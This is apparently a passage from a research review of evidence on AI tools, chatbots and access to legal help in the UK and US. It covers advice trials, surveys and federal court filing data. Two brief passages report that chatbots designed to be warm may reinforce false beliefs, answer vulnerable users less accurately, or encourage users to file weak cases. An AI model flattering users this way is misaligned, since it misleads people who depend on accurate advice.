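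Clients at the clinic may well have received better help, but the clinic did not necessarily see more of them. Suppose AI cuts the research and checking in an hour-long appointment from 20 minutes to 10. The clinic could see 20% more people in a day if it shortened appointments to 50 minutes, but no more than before if it kept them at an hour. A productivity survey would show the same improvement either way.

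In LawNext's *Legal Aid Organizations Embrace AI at Twice the Rate of Other Lawyers* (2025), 90% of 112 legal aid professionals thought that using AI to its full potential would let them serve more people. This is a best-case expectation, and only 40% of them used AI at least once a week. A funder could easily test it by giving the tools to some offices at random and counting how many clients each office helped, and with what results.

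Chien and Kim expect only modest growth from giving lawyers better tools and see more potential in systems that legal aid lawyers design for the public. Such systems take time to build. Five student teams at Stanford spent the first half of 2026 working on AI tools with three legal aid groups, and Stanford Legal Design Lab (2026) reports that none of the tools was ready for wide release by that summer.

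### Caddy at Citizens Advice

Citizens Advice is a network of charities in England and Wales that gives free advice on benefits, debt, housing and energy bills. Its trainee advisers often need a supervisor's help while talking to a client, and supervisors are scarce. One local group, covering Stockport, Oldham, Rochdale and Trafford, worked with the British government's AI team to build an assistant called Caddy.

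The adviser types a question into the chat software the office already uses. Caddy searches the government's website and Citizens Advice's own guidance, then drafts an answer with links. A supervisor reads the draft, edits it if necessary, and approves or rejects it. Once it is approved, the adviser passes the advice on to the client, who always deals with a person. Other legal tools use a similar retrieval design, but with Caddy a supervisor reviews every answer before it can harm a client.

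The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Caddy* gives initial results from a randomised trial of an AI tool, also called Caddy, that drafts answers for advisers and sends them to supervisors for approval. Supervisors could pass on 80% of the drafts without revision, and approved answers arrived in about four minutes. Advisers with Caddy were twice as likely as those without it to report confidence in their advice, and 1.5 times as likely to resolve the client's issue.

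The last figure is the most important and the hardest to interpret. DSIT does not give the underlying rates, so an increase of 1.5 times could mean a rise from 10% to 15% or from 60% to 90%. It also does not say who decided that an issue was resolved. An adviser may consider a benefits problem resolved when the call ends, while the client is still waiting for the money. Caddy's effect would be one of the best results for AI in legal help if the rates were high and someone had checked them with clients, but without that information it is only promising.

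The 80% approval rate does not depend on the randomised comparison, because advisers without Caddy had no drafts to approve. It also measures how many answers supervisors accepted, which is not quite the same as how many were correct. Stanford Legal Design Lab's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* treats the two as equivalent. But the benefits caseworkers in Los Angeles often accepted plausible wrong suggestions, and a busy supervisor might do the same, though probably less often. A second expert could check this by grading the approved answers.

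The Stanford Legal Design Lab describes a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, where the wait for an answer fell from ten minutes to four. The lab calls this a 50% reduction, although it is 60%. It also says the time saved would allow tens of thousands more clients to get help, but this is a projection that assumes waiting for supervisors limits the number of clients. Offices with too few advisers or phone lines would gain less.

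The pilot also helped explain why supervisors did not approve some drafts. The two websites Caddy drew on did not cover every specialised question about benefits or debt, and Caddy did badly when an adviser's question was vague. Advisers can learn to ask better questions, and the developers planned to have Caddy ask follow-up questions. Citizens Advice hopes to collect a bank of fully checked answers and eventually offer clients a chatbot for basic questions. Supervisors can manage the one draft in five that needs attention, but those drafts would go uncorrected if clients received them directly.

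### Letters after a debt advice call

National Debtline, a free British service run by the charity Money Advice Trust, sends clients a letter after an advice call to confirm what the adviser recommended. Software currently assembles these letters from standard text, and people in the debt advice sector complain that the results are too long and too general to act on. Money Advice Trust's *Using AI to personalise customers' “Confirmation of Advice” letters* (2026) describes an attempt to have an AI model write the letters from the call transcript instead.

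Writing the letters is a narrower task than answering a legal question, because a trained adviser has already worked out the answer. The model has to repeat that answer accurately and list the client's next steps. In each of two pilots, 20 advisers judged the letters against the advice they had given.

| Advisers' judgment of the letter | First pilot (191 letters) | Second pilot (370 letters) |
|---|---|---|
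| It repeats the advice correctly | 72.8% | 81.1% |
| It leaves out something it should include | 13.2% | 13.2% |
| It includes something it should not | 39.8% | 25.4% |
| Some of the language may be wrong or confusing | 28.9% | 27.0% |
| No fault on any of the four points | 34.6% | 46.2% |

The developers refined the model between the pilots, and it added much less unwanted material in the second, but it still repeated the advice incorrectly in nearly one letter in five. Overall, advisers considered 48.1% of the letters ready to send and another 44.6% usable after two or three minutes of editing. They rejected the remaining 7.3%.

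Comparing these figures with the table shows that the overall rating is lenient. Far more letters misstated the advice than advisers rejected, so advisers must have thought many of these errors quick to correct. That was true for someone who had been on the call, but a client with several debts, who may have phoned because she was confused, might not notice that the letter told her to pay the wrong one first.

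Human review is therefore essential, as Joseph accepts on the charity's behalf in *Harnessing AI to transform Confirmation of Advice letters* (2026). The existing letters go out automatically and take no adviser time, but someone would have to read every AI letter and edit nearly half of them. Editing alone would take roughly one and a half to two and a quarter hours per 100 letters. More than 168,000 people used National Debtline's advice and tools in 2025 (Credit Connect, *Debt charity helped more than 216,000 tackle £2.9bn of debt last year*, 2026), so even a few minutes per letter could add up to a great deal of work.

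The new AI letters save no labour over the old ones, so they are worth having only if clients do better with them. Money Advice Trust acknowledges that it has so far assumed that they do. It plans to send clients different versions and compare the results. If clients who get the AI letters contact their creditors sooner or keep up more of their repayments, the extra adviser time may be well spent. Otherwise, advisers could use that time to answer more calls.

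### A housing chatbot in Southwark

A trial in the London borough of Southwark comes closest to testing whether a chatbot improves the lives of people who cannot pay for advice. The chatbot, Housing Helper, assesses a resident's situation, gives advice and drafts letters to landlords or the council, in more than 100 languages. It uses government guidance and material from Citizens Advice and the housing charity Shelter. Southwark Council identifies residents who might benefit. Half of them, chosen at random, are offered the chatbot, and the other half get the usual services (Centre for Homelessness Impact, *AI chatbot to offer housing advice*, 2026).

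The trial covers about 9,000 households, according to Arundel and Whelan in *Building Capacity for AI and Evaluation in Homelessness Prevention*. In February 2026 recruitment was about to begin, and the Centre expected final results in spring 2027. One of the main doubts about free advice is whether it reaches people who have not yet recognised a legal problem. This trial can reach them because the council contacts the residents, though residents still have to open and use the chatbot.

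Arundel explains that the Centre will measure "homelessness duties owed". An English council owes such a duty when it accepts that someone is homeless, or likely to become homeless soon, and qualifies for its help. This outcome is far more informative than user satisfaction, and the council records it for both groups whether or not anyone answers a survey.

But the number of duties could rise or fall if the chatbot works. A tenant who gets her landlord to withdraw an invalid eviction notice no longer needs the council's help, so the number falls. A family sleeping on a friend's sofa may learn from the chatbot that the council has to help them, and apply. The number then rises because the family has gained access to justice. If both happen equally often, the chatbot will seem to have had no effect. The Centre could tell these effects apart by also recording how many people applied, why they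 qualified and whether they still had a home some months later.

The trial may also miss a real benefit if few people use the chatbot. Suppose, for illustration, that without the chatbot the council would owe a duty to 5% of households. With 4,500 households in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a fall of about 1.3 percentage points. If half of the households used the chatbot, it would have to lower the rate among users by 2.6 points, or about half, to produce that fall. If only a fifth used it, it would have to lower the rate among users by 6.4 points, which is more than the full 5%. A finding of no difference could therefore mean that few people opened the chatbot, rather than that its advice was useless.

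Residents in the comparison group can use ChatGPT or another general chatbot whenever they like, so the trial tests what an offer of Housing Helper adds to the help people already find for themselves in 2026. This is the right comparison for a council deciding whether to pay for Housing Helper, but a poor test of whether AI advice helps at all. A later trial could find a different result as general chatbots improve and more residents use them.

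### Eviction cases in Los Angeles

Stanford researchers are working with the Los Angeles Superior Court on changes to the court itself. More than half of the tenants in the county's eviction cases filed no answer in 2023, and about a third of the cases ended in default judgments, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court*. Nearly 92% of landlords had a lawyer, compared with about 14% of tenants. The team analysed about 150,000 filings and interviewed more than 100 court users. It found that tenants struggled to understand notices and deadlines, and that court staff had no clear way to direct them to help.

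A randomised trial is testing a redesigned notice system that combines clearer paper notices with text-message reminders and free online access to the court papers. The system doesn't require a chatbot, so the trial is a useful comparison for AI. If a text message gets many more tenants to respond, a court can prevent some defaults without software that interprets anyone's legal position. If tenants receive the reminder and still do not respond, they may need help with what to write, or may see no point in responding.

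The team will also test three newer tools. One uses AI to help court staff find legal errors in a default judgment before the court enters it. It resembles the assistant that law students used to review debt cases, but the team will test this one in a working court.

Another tool will ask people about their situation, refer them to suitable legal help and explain how to get it. Referrals are easy to count, but a referral may achieve little if the legal aid office is full, so it is more useful to compare how many people received help and how their cases ended. The third tool is an online platform where the two sides can try to settle, which the team is designing with the American Arbitration Association and a company called ODR.com. A high settlement rate would not by itself show that the platform helps tenants, since a tenant without a lawyer might settle by agreeing to leave a home she had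 a right to keep. The researchers would need to compare the terms of the settlements with the results of similar cases in court.

Stanford plans to study participation and outcomes across the project. The new grant provides up to three years of support. The university gave no date for results when it announced the grant.

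## Surveys of who uses AI for legal problems

Most people who take a legal problem to a chatbot do so outside any research trial, so researchers have to use surveys to learn about it. The largest independent survey so far comes from the United Kingdom, where JUSTICE, a legal charity, and the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group, questioned 3,287 people between December 2025 and January 2026.

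JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports that 1,428 of these people had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and that 233 of them (16.3%) had used an AI chatbot for help, information or advice about it. Allowing only for sampling error, the true figure could be between about 14% and 18%. Use is probably higher now, because some of the disputes went back to early 2024, when fewer people had tried a chatbot for anything.

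Among people with a dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for it, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64. Disputes were about equally common at every age. Chatbot users were also more likely than other people to be male and to have a job, though JUSTICE does not say by how much.

Only 6% of the users, or about 14 people, relied on the chatbot alone, which is 1% of everyone with a dispute. People who would have had no help at all without AI, the group optimists usually have in mind, were therefore rare in this sample. But the other sources included friends, search engines and government websites, so many users may still have had no help from anyone who knew the law.

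Chatbot users drew on 3.7 sources on average, compared with 1.9 for everyone else. Even if the 3.7 includes the chatbot, they still consulted more of the other sources. This may mean that chatbots appeal to people who are already good at finding help. It may also mean that people with serious or long-running disputes try many sources, including chatbots.

Users were less likely to have sought a solicitor's advice (33.9% compared with 44.6%), and somewhat more likely to have gone to Citizens Advice or a legal helpline. The difference in the use of solicitors is too large to be due to chance, but its cause is unclear. Some users may have been unable to afford a solicitor, as the optimists would expect. Others may be what Shah and Levy call switchers, who would have paid for one before chatbots existed. Or younger people may have more disputes about things like faulty goods, which seldom justify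 a solicitor's fee. JUSTICE does not report users' incomes or the order in which they tried each source, so its figures cannot be used to choose between these explanations.

### What people asked

About a third of the users, 77 people, gave the researchers screenshots or copied text from their conversations. Consumer disputes, housing and employment came up often, and JUSTICE notes that the problems largely fall outside the scope of legal aid.

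The most common requests were direct questions about rights and procedure. One person asked what happens in court and how to address the magistrates, according to the Law Gazette. Requests for help with drafting were also very common. Many people asked the chatbot to make a letter they had already written more forceful or friendlier, while others asked it to write the whole letter. One person had heard from a bailiff about council tax on a home they had left months earlier, and asked for "a script for me to say on the phone".

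Some of the users already had a lawyer. One pasted in an email from their solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language". Another was unimpressed that a solicitor handling a property purchase had checked a building's height on Google Maps. A second opinion from AI may get these people better service, but they already had legal help. Davies (2026), in *Sending your lawyer AI research could increase your legal bill*, writes that clients of his criminal defence practice in Kansas sometimes send 20 pages of AI research when they have one question, and that checking every argument can add to the bill.

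Many people also wanted reassurance. One felt "lost and powerless" at the prospect of losing a job, and another was scared of going to court. JUSTICE's press release *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) cites evidence that chatbots designed to be warm are more likely to reinforce false beliefs, and that they answer least accurately when the user sounds vulnerable. If so, a frightened tenant may get a worse answer than a calm tenant who asks the same question. The researchers have so far analysed what people asked but not the quality of the replies, so it is not yet known whether this happened in the 77 conversations.

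People chose which conversations to share, and someone who had followed bad advice or told the chatbot something painful may well have withheld that conversation. The shared conversations are therefore useful for seeing the range of things people ask for, but they don't reliably show how common each one is.

JUSTICE believes the collection is unique. A larger set of real questions comes from a Czech experiment described in *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025), in which 1,252 members of the public sent 3,847 questions to GPT-4 between May and July 2023. They did so through Frank Bold, a legal organisation that had invited them to try it, whereas the British users had turned to a general chatbot on their own initiative.

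### Is the justice gap widening?

JUSTICE infers from the differences in use that women, older people and unemployed people with unmet legal needs are not benefiting equally. It says the justice gap for these groups "may be widening, not closing". Ellen Lefley, the charity's deputy legal director, goes further in the press release, saying AI is "not helping the most excluded or marginalised".

The sample came from Prolific, an online panel of paid survey respondents. The researchers set quotas to match the UK population by age, gender and ethnicity, but the panel cannot include people who are offline, and its older members are probably more comfortable with computers than most people their age. The real difference in use between young and old could therefore be larger than the survey results show, which makes JUSTICE's concern about older people more plausible.

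The inference about unemployed people is weaker. People without a job include pensioners and students as well as jobseekers, and pensioners would use chatbots less because of their age alone. JUSTICE does not say whether the differences by employment and gender remain after controlling for age and type of dispute.

A group that uses chatbots less may still benefit more from them. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of men with a dispute use a chatbot and that it raises their chance of a good result by 5 percentage points, for an average gain of 1 point across all men with a dispute. If only 12% of women with a dispute use one, but each gains 10 points because they had less help to begin with, the average gain across all women with a dispute is 1.2 points. If the advice does more harm than good, the people who use it least are better off. JUSTICE has not yet studied how the disputes ended,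 but it plans follow-up interviews to find out whether people acted on the chatbots' advice.

"Widening" could mean that young men get more help while older women get the same as before, which leaves older women further behind but no worse off. It could also mean that older women's own justice gap grows, which happens only if they lose help they would otherwise have had. JUSTICE mentions one way this could happen. It has heard anecdotal reports that advice organisations are struggling with the quantity of AI-generated documents people bring them, and reading those documents leaves advisers less time for clients who have never used a chatbot. An advice charity could check this by recording how long cases with AI-generated documents take.

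A single survey cannot show a trend, and the best data on trends are American and cover chatbot use of every kind. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults, conducted in February 2026. It found that 50% of men and 47% of women used chatbots, compared with a gap of 11 percentage points two years earlier, though more men than women used them daily (27% compared with 20%). If British legal users follow the same path, the difference between men and women may soon be small. The difference by age looks more lasting, since only 23% of Americans aged 65 or over used a chatbot.

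### How many people ask AI about the law

Commercial surveys give much higher figures than JUSTICE. Clio's *2026 Legal Trends Report* (2026) puts the share of US adults who have used AI to answer a legal question at 24%. Another 40% would consider it, and 46% would consult AI before contacting a lawyer. Clio sells software to law firms, so it has an interest in persuading lawyers that their clients' habits are changing.

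JUSTICE's 233 users were 7% of everyone it questioned, which is the share to compare with Clio's figure. Both surveys could be right, because JUSTICE counted only people who had used a chatbot for a dispute in the past two years, while Clio's figure covers any legal question. Someone who once asked what "probate" means would count in Clio's survey but not in JUSTICE's. The surveys also covered different countries, which may explain part of the difference.

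Other commercial figures vary even more, mostly because the companies count different groups of people. In Clio's *2025 Legal Trends Report* (2025), published a year earlier, 50% of "future clients" had already asked AI for legal help. Future clients are people who are about to need a lawyer, so the later figure of 24% does not mean that use has halved. The law firm Kolmogorov Law found that 56% of AI users seek legal advice from chatbots, according to KVIA's *The ChatGPT subpoena revolution*. If about half of adults use chatbots, as in the Pew survey, that would be 27% of adults, which is close to Clio's 24%. The highest figure, 65%, appears in the headline of Rev's *Survey*. Like Clio, Rev sells to lawyers.

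Surveys about chatbot use may also miss some legal use of AI. Search engines now often put an AI summary above their results, and 60% of the adults in the Pew survey said they read these summaries. Another 10% were not sure whether they had. A tenant who searches for "landlord kept my deposit" and reads the summary has received an AI answer to a legal question, but she might truthfully say she has never used a chatbot. People who avoid chatbots may therefore still get some of the same help and mistakes through search.

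### Income and digital exclusion

JUSTICE gives no results by income, and neither do Clio's headline figures. The Pew survey does, for chatbot use in general.

| US adults, February 2026 | Use chatbots | Have heard nothing about chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Lower income | 41% | 20% |
| Middle income | 49% | 10% |
| Upper income | 66% | 4% |
| Aged 18–29 | 66% | 5% |
| Aged 30–49 | 61% | 7% |
| Aged 50–64 | 42% | 11% |
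| Aged 65 or over | 23% | 30% |

In February 2026, 41% of lower-income Americans used chatbots, so at most 41% could have been asking one about their legal problems, and many of them will have used one only for other things. Chatbots are free to try, yet people with high incomes were about 1.6 times as likely to use one as people with low incomes. Some of this gap may be due to work, since 38% of employed adults use chatbots for their jobs.

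Better access and training would lead only some non-users to try chatbots. Gottfried and colleagues asked non-users about five possible reasons for not using them. Six in ten said lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third said the same of not knowing how to use one. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to use a chatbot in the next year. People with no general interest in chatbots might still try one after receiving a court summons, but these answers give little reason to expect this.

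Only one survey combines income with legal questions, and it is another marketing poll by Kolmogorov Law, of 1,000 US adults in January 2026. Stacker's *The AI trust gap* (2026) reports that nearly 29% of people in households earning under $50,000 would not trust AI with any legal task, compared with 8% in households earning $150,000 or more. About seven in ten of the poorer respondents would still trust it with at least one. The law firm suggests that people with less money see more risk in a mistake because they could not absorb the loss. Unfamiliarity is a simpler explanation, given how many lower-income adults have never heard of chatbots. The poll measured trust rather than use, but its results are consistent with the Pew figures.

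Keating and Gosling (2026), in *AI in Legal Services*, surveyed 1,000 people in February and March 2026 for the Legal Services Board, which oversees the regulators of lawyers in England and Wales. They asked respondents what they expected from legal AI, but not whether they had used it for a problem of their own. The survey also excluded anyone who had never used a legal service, so it must have left out some of the people who get no professional help with their legal problems. That group makes up around 32% of adults with a legal problem in England and Wales, according to the Board's *AI tools show real promise to increase access to legal services*.

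Keating and Gosling found that older and less digitally confident people were more cautious about legal AI and wanted more protection from it. Many of the five experts they interviewed feared a two-tier system. The surveys also suggest that many people on low incomes may use neither a lawyer nor AI.

There is even less evidence on disability and language. Keating and Gosling made sure their workshops included disabled people, but they compared survey answers by age, gender, region, ethnicity and attitudes to technology, not by disability. One person who shared a chatbot conversation with JUSTICE feared losing a job offer after asking for adjustments under the Equality Act. So some disabled people do take legal problems to chatbots, but nobody has counted how many.

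The Pew survey found that 70% of English-speaking Asian Americans used chatbots, a far higher share than in other groups. The figure excludes those who don't speak English, who have the most trouble reading an English eviction notice and might gain the most from a chatbot that explains it in their own language.

Better sampling would help with several of these problems. In *The financial lives of UK people with debts in 2024*, the British government's Money and Pensions Service explains that it adds face-to-face interviews when measuring how many people need debt advice, to reach people aged 75 and over and those in deprived communities. A survey of legal AI could do the same, which would cost more than an online panel but would include the people JUSTICE is most worried about.

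### People who qualify for legal aid

None of these surveys measures how many people eligible for legal aid use AI for their legal problems. Pew's lower-income tier does not match the income limits for American legal aid, and its questions were not about law. LawNext reports that 74% of American legal aid organisations use AI, but that figure covers use by staff, not clients. Fee-waiver records leave out everyone who never goes to court.

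In Britain, researchers would need to know both people's incomes and their types of legal problem, because legal aid does not cover many common disputes, however poor the person is. The Solicitors Regulation Authority was studying people's experiences of legal AI tools when Keating and Gosling wrote in April 2026, and its results may help if they include both.

The wording of the questions also matters. Legal Futures' *Solicitors "have more positive view of their services" than consumers do* reports that research for the same regulator suggests people of low socio-economic status could benefit from training in recognising legal problems. A survey that asks about "legal disputes" may therefore miss poorer people who, like many of Sandefur's respondents, put a problem down to bad luck, even if they have described it to a chatbot.

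The Legal Services Corporation's 2021 survey avoided this difficulty by listing specific problems, and its low-income respondents were roughly the people American legal aid serves. If the Corporation repeated the survey and asked what people had used for each problem, with chatbots and search summaries among the choices, it could measure directly how many low-income people use AI and for which problems.

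## Court records since chatbots became widely available

Courts record every case, so researchers using these records do not depend on who agrees to answer a survey. The records show who had a lawyer and how each case ended, but seldom what litigants earn and almost never whether they used a chatbot. The most detailed studies so far cover the American federal courts. These courts hear disputes about federal law, such as discrimination and consumer credit, and disputes over more than $75,000 between people from different states. Most evictions, debt collections and divorces go to state courts.

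### More people suing without a lawyer

Shah and Levy analysed more than 4.5 million federal civil cases, leaving out prisoners' cases and mass litigation. For almost two decades, about 11% of these cases involved someone without a lawyer. The share began to rise in fiscal year 2024, which started in October 2023.

| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil filings |
|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 (average) | 23,210 | about 11% |
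| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% |

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found much the same in about 2.8 million filings. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.33% of cases before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% after it. Their share reached 22.3% in the last quarter of fiscal 2025. It did not clearly jump at the release, but its growth rose from less than 0.1 percentage points a year before to about 3 points a year after. That fits people gradually taking up a new technology, though other slow changes could produce the same curve.

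Almost all of the increase came from people bringing cases rather than defending them. According to Shah and Levy, cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year in 2015–2022 to 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from 4,650 to 3,896.

The increase was also concentrated in what Shah and Levy call "simple" cases, such as civil rights, foreclosure and employment discrimination. In "complex" cases, such as patents, insurance and product liability, the self-represented share barely changed. Shah and Levy think this suggests that AI helps most where writing the first document is most of the work. The federal courts already published fill-in complaint forms before chatbots became available, and these covered the kinds of claim that make up 63% of the simple cases and none of the complex ones.

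However, Shah and Levy sorted types of case by how often people had brought them without a lawyer before 2022. Anything that led more people to sue without a lawyer, including a recession, would probably show up first in the types of case where this was already common. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence of AI's effect than it appears.

In all but six states, more people filed without a lawyer in 2025 than in any single year from 2005 to 2022, so a new rule or more helpful staff at one courthouse cannot explain the increase.

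Vermont is the most extreme case. Its federal court used to receive about 45 self-represented cases a year, but in fiscal 2024 it received more than 1,100. Nearly all of the increase came from immigrants who wanted the court to order the immigration service to decide a delayed application, such as one for a green card. They chose Vermont because its court is small and quick. One widely shared guide on Reddit recommended drafting the petition with Microsoft's free Copilot chatbot and then paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it. Shah and Levy do not report how many applicants got a decision. Some may have got one without winning in court, since the agency can end such a case by deciding the application. Vermont accounts for only about half a percentage point of the national share in 2024, but it is the clearest example of how a chatbot can bring new people to court.

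### Whether AI caused the rise

Everyone in the United States got access to ChatGPT at the same time, so Shah and Levy have no comparison group of courts or people without it. They can only compare the years after 2022 with the years before, and they do not claim to have proved that AI caused the rise.

To check whether AI-written text was reaching the courts, researchers randomly selected 200 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from each year between 2019 and 2026 and ran them through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. Pangram flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 3.5% of those from 2024, 10.5% from 2025 and 18% from early 2026. With only 200 complaints per year, the true figure for 2026 could be from about 13% to 24%.

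Georgetown Law doubts the accuracy of Pangram, the detector. The research that Shah and Levy cite for its accuracy did not test it on legal text. AI detectors tend to flag writing by people who use English as a second language, and they can miss AI text that has been paraphrased. But Pangram wrongly flagged only one of the 800 older complaints, which suggests that it seldom mistakes a human's complaint for a chatbot's. If it misses paraphrased text, the true share is above 18%.

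Georgetown Law also mistakenly describes the 1,600 documents as filings by self-represented people. The sample included lawyers' complaints, and probably too many of them, because it came from a public archive to which mainly lawyers, journalists and researchers add documents. The mistake obscures a better objection, which is that the test shows AI text spreading through federal complaints in general but cannot show how much of it comes from people without lawyers.

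Cohen-Sasson's evidence is more direct on this point. It comes from 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a mixed category called "other statutory". Cohen-Sasson ranked each complaint from 0 to 1 on three features common in AI writing, and added up the ranks:

score = evenness of sentence length + use of words typical of AI + variety of vocabulary

A complaint counted as AI-like if it scored above 2.25 out of 3, which means that it ranked above three-quarters of the others on average across the features measured. Some people wrote this way before ChatGPT, so the increase is more useful than the total. The AI-like share rose by 13.9 percentage points among complaints that people wrote freely and by 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

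The score misses anyone who used AI for planning or heavily edited its text, and it flags some people who had no help. In the closed cases for which Cohen-Sasson compares outcomes, 17.5% of the freely written complaints were AI-like. Compared with a rise of 13.9 points, this suggests that roughly one in five of the AI-like complaints would have scored as high without AI.

Georgetown Law offers two other explanations for the rise in filings. One is economic hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and people who fall behind on their debts get sued and cannot afford lawyers. But those people are defendants, and the number of self-represented defendants in federal court fell. Hardship could still create plaintiffs, such as people who lose their jobs and sue their employers.

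The recession that began in 2007 allows a rough comparison. Georgetown Law finds a 42% rise in self-represented federal filings between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports a rise of nearly 13% from 2007 to 2013. Research cited by Shah and Levy found that the recession hardly affected the self-represented share. Even the 42% rise is smaller than the 52% rise from fiscal 2023 to fiscal 2025, when the country was not in recession.

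Georgetown Law adds that the upward trend started in 2021, before ChatGPT. The rise from 2021 to 2022 was probably a recovery from the pandemic. In one of Shah and Levy's two databases, which gives somewhat higher shares than the table above, the self-represented share was 14.1% in 2019, 12.5% in 2021, 14.1% again in 2022, and 19.9% by 2025.

The other explanation is that federal agencies have stopped suing on people's behalf. By October 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had dismissed or rolled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had frozen new litigation and lost 70% of its lawyers. Some people with consumer or civil rights complaints may well have gone to court themselves as a result. But the Trump administration took office in January 2025, and 3.1 of the 5.4 percentage points that the self-represented share gained between 2023 and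 2025 had come by September 2024. Weaker enforcement could explain part of the steep rise in 2025, but not the earlier increase.

AI is therefore the most plausible main cause, though nobody knows how many of the roughly 18,000 additional cases a year depended on it. Jason Tashea of the National Center for State Courts told Law360 Pulse that the important question, which "no one has been able to answer", is whether AI drives cases that would not otherwise have come to court. Courts could get a rough answer by asking people, when they file, whether they used AI and whether they first looked for a lawyer.

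### How the cases ended

Recent cases are hard to compare with older ones because the slower recent cases are still open. If half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, cases filed last year will seem to end quickly because only the six-month ones are over. Shah and Levy deal with this by counting only outcomes within 180 days of filing, and only for cases filed at least 180 days before their data end.

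| How self-represented cases ended within 180 days | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| The judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
| The two sides settled | 20% | 23% |
| The self-represented side lost | 19% | 13% |
| The self-represented side won | under 1% | under 1% |

Georgetown Law mentions the fall in losses and the rise in settlements as possible signs that people without lawyers are doing better, but leaves out the rise in dismissals. A plaintiff whose case is dismissed usually gets nothing, just like one who loses. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, so the improvement is about three percentage points rather than six.

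Some of the shift may also come from a change in who represented themselves. Cases in which only the defendant lacked a lawyer fell from about 19% of self-represented cases to 9%. A defendant who cannot answer a claim loses, while courts usually dismiss a plaintiff's weak claim. If Shah and Levy's outcomes cover both kinds of case, as their categories suggest, a smaller share of defendants would reduce losses and increase dismissals even if nobody's chances had changed.

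The number of settlements is more encouraging. Self-represented cases ending within 180 days rose from about 2,000 a quarter to more than 4,000 by mid-2025. Among these cases, settlements rose from about 390 a quarter to over 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to over 2,500. Roughly a quarter of the additional cases therefore settled, slightly better than the old rate. If AI had mainly brought hopeless claims to court, the settled share should have fallen.

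However, Shah and Levy do not report how much the plaintiffs received in settlements, which can be worth a great deal or very little. A defendant may pay a small sum just to avoid a lawyer's bill. The study's 180-day limit also excludes longer cases, including most that reach trial.

Cohen-Sasson compared AI-like complaints with other freely written complaints from the same period, and the results are less favourable to AI. The AI-like complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per 1,000 words, compared with 4.4 in the others. But judges dismissed 61.1% of the AI-like complaints, compared with 53.6% of the others, and 47.8% ended before the defendant had answered, compared with 39.0%.

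Cohen-Sasson suggests several reasons. Federal judges ask whether the facts in a complaint make the claim plausible, and extra citations do not supply missing facts. AI may also have removed two checks on weak cases: the effort of writing a complaint and a lawyer's warning that the case was poor. A chatbot that tends to agree with its user may instead encourage the user to file a weak case.

But the gap in dismissals may be partly due to timing. Cohen-Sasson included every case that had closed, without a fixed limit like Shah and Levy's 180 days. AI-like complaints became more common over time, so they are newer on average than the others. A new case that has already closed is likely to have ended in a quick dismissal. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still open. Comparing complaints filed in the same quarter over the same number of days would show how much of the gap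 remains.

Part of the gap between the two groups could also reflect how carefully people use AI, not just whether they use it. Chatbot text pasted unchanged into a complaint is easy to spot, but people who check and rewrite it may be counted in the comparison group.

The win rates are too uncertain to support any conclusion. Plaintiffs with AI-like complaints won three of the 47 cases that ended in a clear judgment (6.4%), compared with 8.4% for other plaintiffs. One more win would have made the two rates almost equal, and their true win rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 17%. Law360 Pulse lists this difference among the signs that AI-drafted filings do worse, but Cohen-Sasson rightly does not.

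A person can also lose a good claim because of how she uses AI. James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer who represents defendants, told Law360 Pulse about a woman who filed five or six very long amended complaints that he believes she wrote with AI's help. The court struck most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski thinks she would have recovered something if a lawyer had represented her.

### Who the additional plaintiffs were

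According to Cohen-Sasson, the share of self-represented filings with a fee waiver, a rough sign of low income, fell from 42.3% before ChatGPT to 35.9% afterwards. The total number of these filings grew so much that the number of poor people who sued did not necessarily fall. Multiplying the share in each period by the average number of filings gives a rough estimate of how many poor people sued.

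| Filings by self-represented plaintiffs, per quarter | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4,152 | 6,423 | 2,271 |
| With a fee waiver (estimate) | 1,760 | 2,310 | 550 |
| Without a fee waiver (estimate) | 2,400 | 4,120 | 1,720 |

By this estimate, filings with a waiver rose by about 31% and those without one by about 72%. People poor enough for a waiver brought more cases than before, but they account for only about a quarter of the increase. The calculation is approximate because it combines averages over long periods, the earlier starting in 2008, and the two sets of figures may not cover exactly the same cases. Judges' willingness to grant waivers may also have changed.

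Many people without a fee waiver still cannot afford a lawyer, since someone who can pay the $405 court fee may not have several thousand dollars for legal help. The middle-income people whom legal aid turns away would mostly be in this group. The fee-waiver figures are therefore evidence against the idea that AI has mainly helped the poorest, but they do not show how many of the other new plaintiffs could not afford a lawyer.

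Some litigants lacked a lawyer for reasons other than money. Nan Zhong, an engineering manager at Google, wanted to sue four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He told Law360 Pulse that he had approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, and none would take the cases. Some did not want to fight such well-funded opponents. Zhong and his son drafted the complaints with AI, and have since partly defeated a university's attempt to have one of them dismissed. They have gained access to a court, but the argument for cheaper legal advice is about people who cannot afford lawyers.

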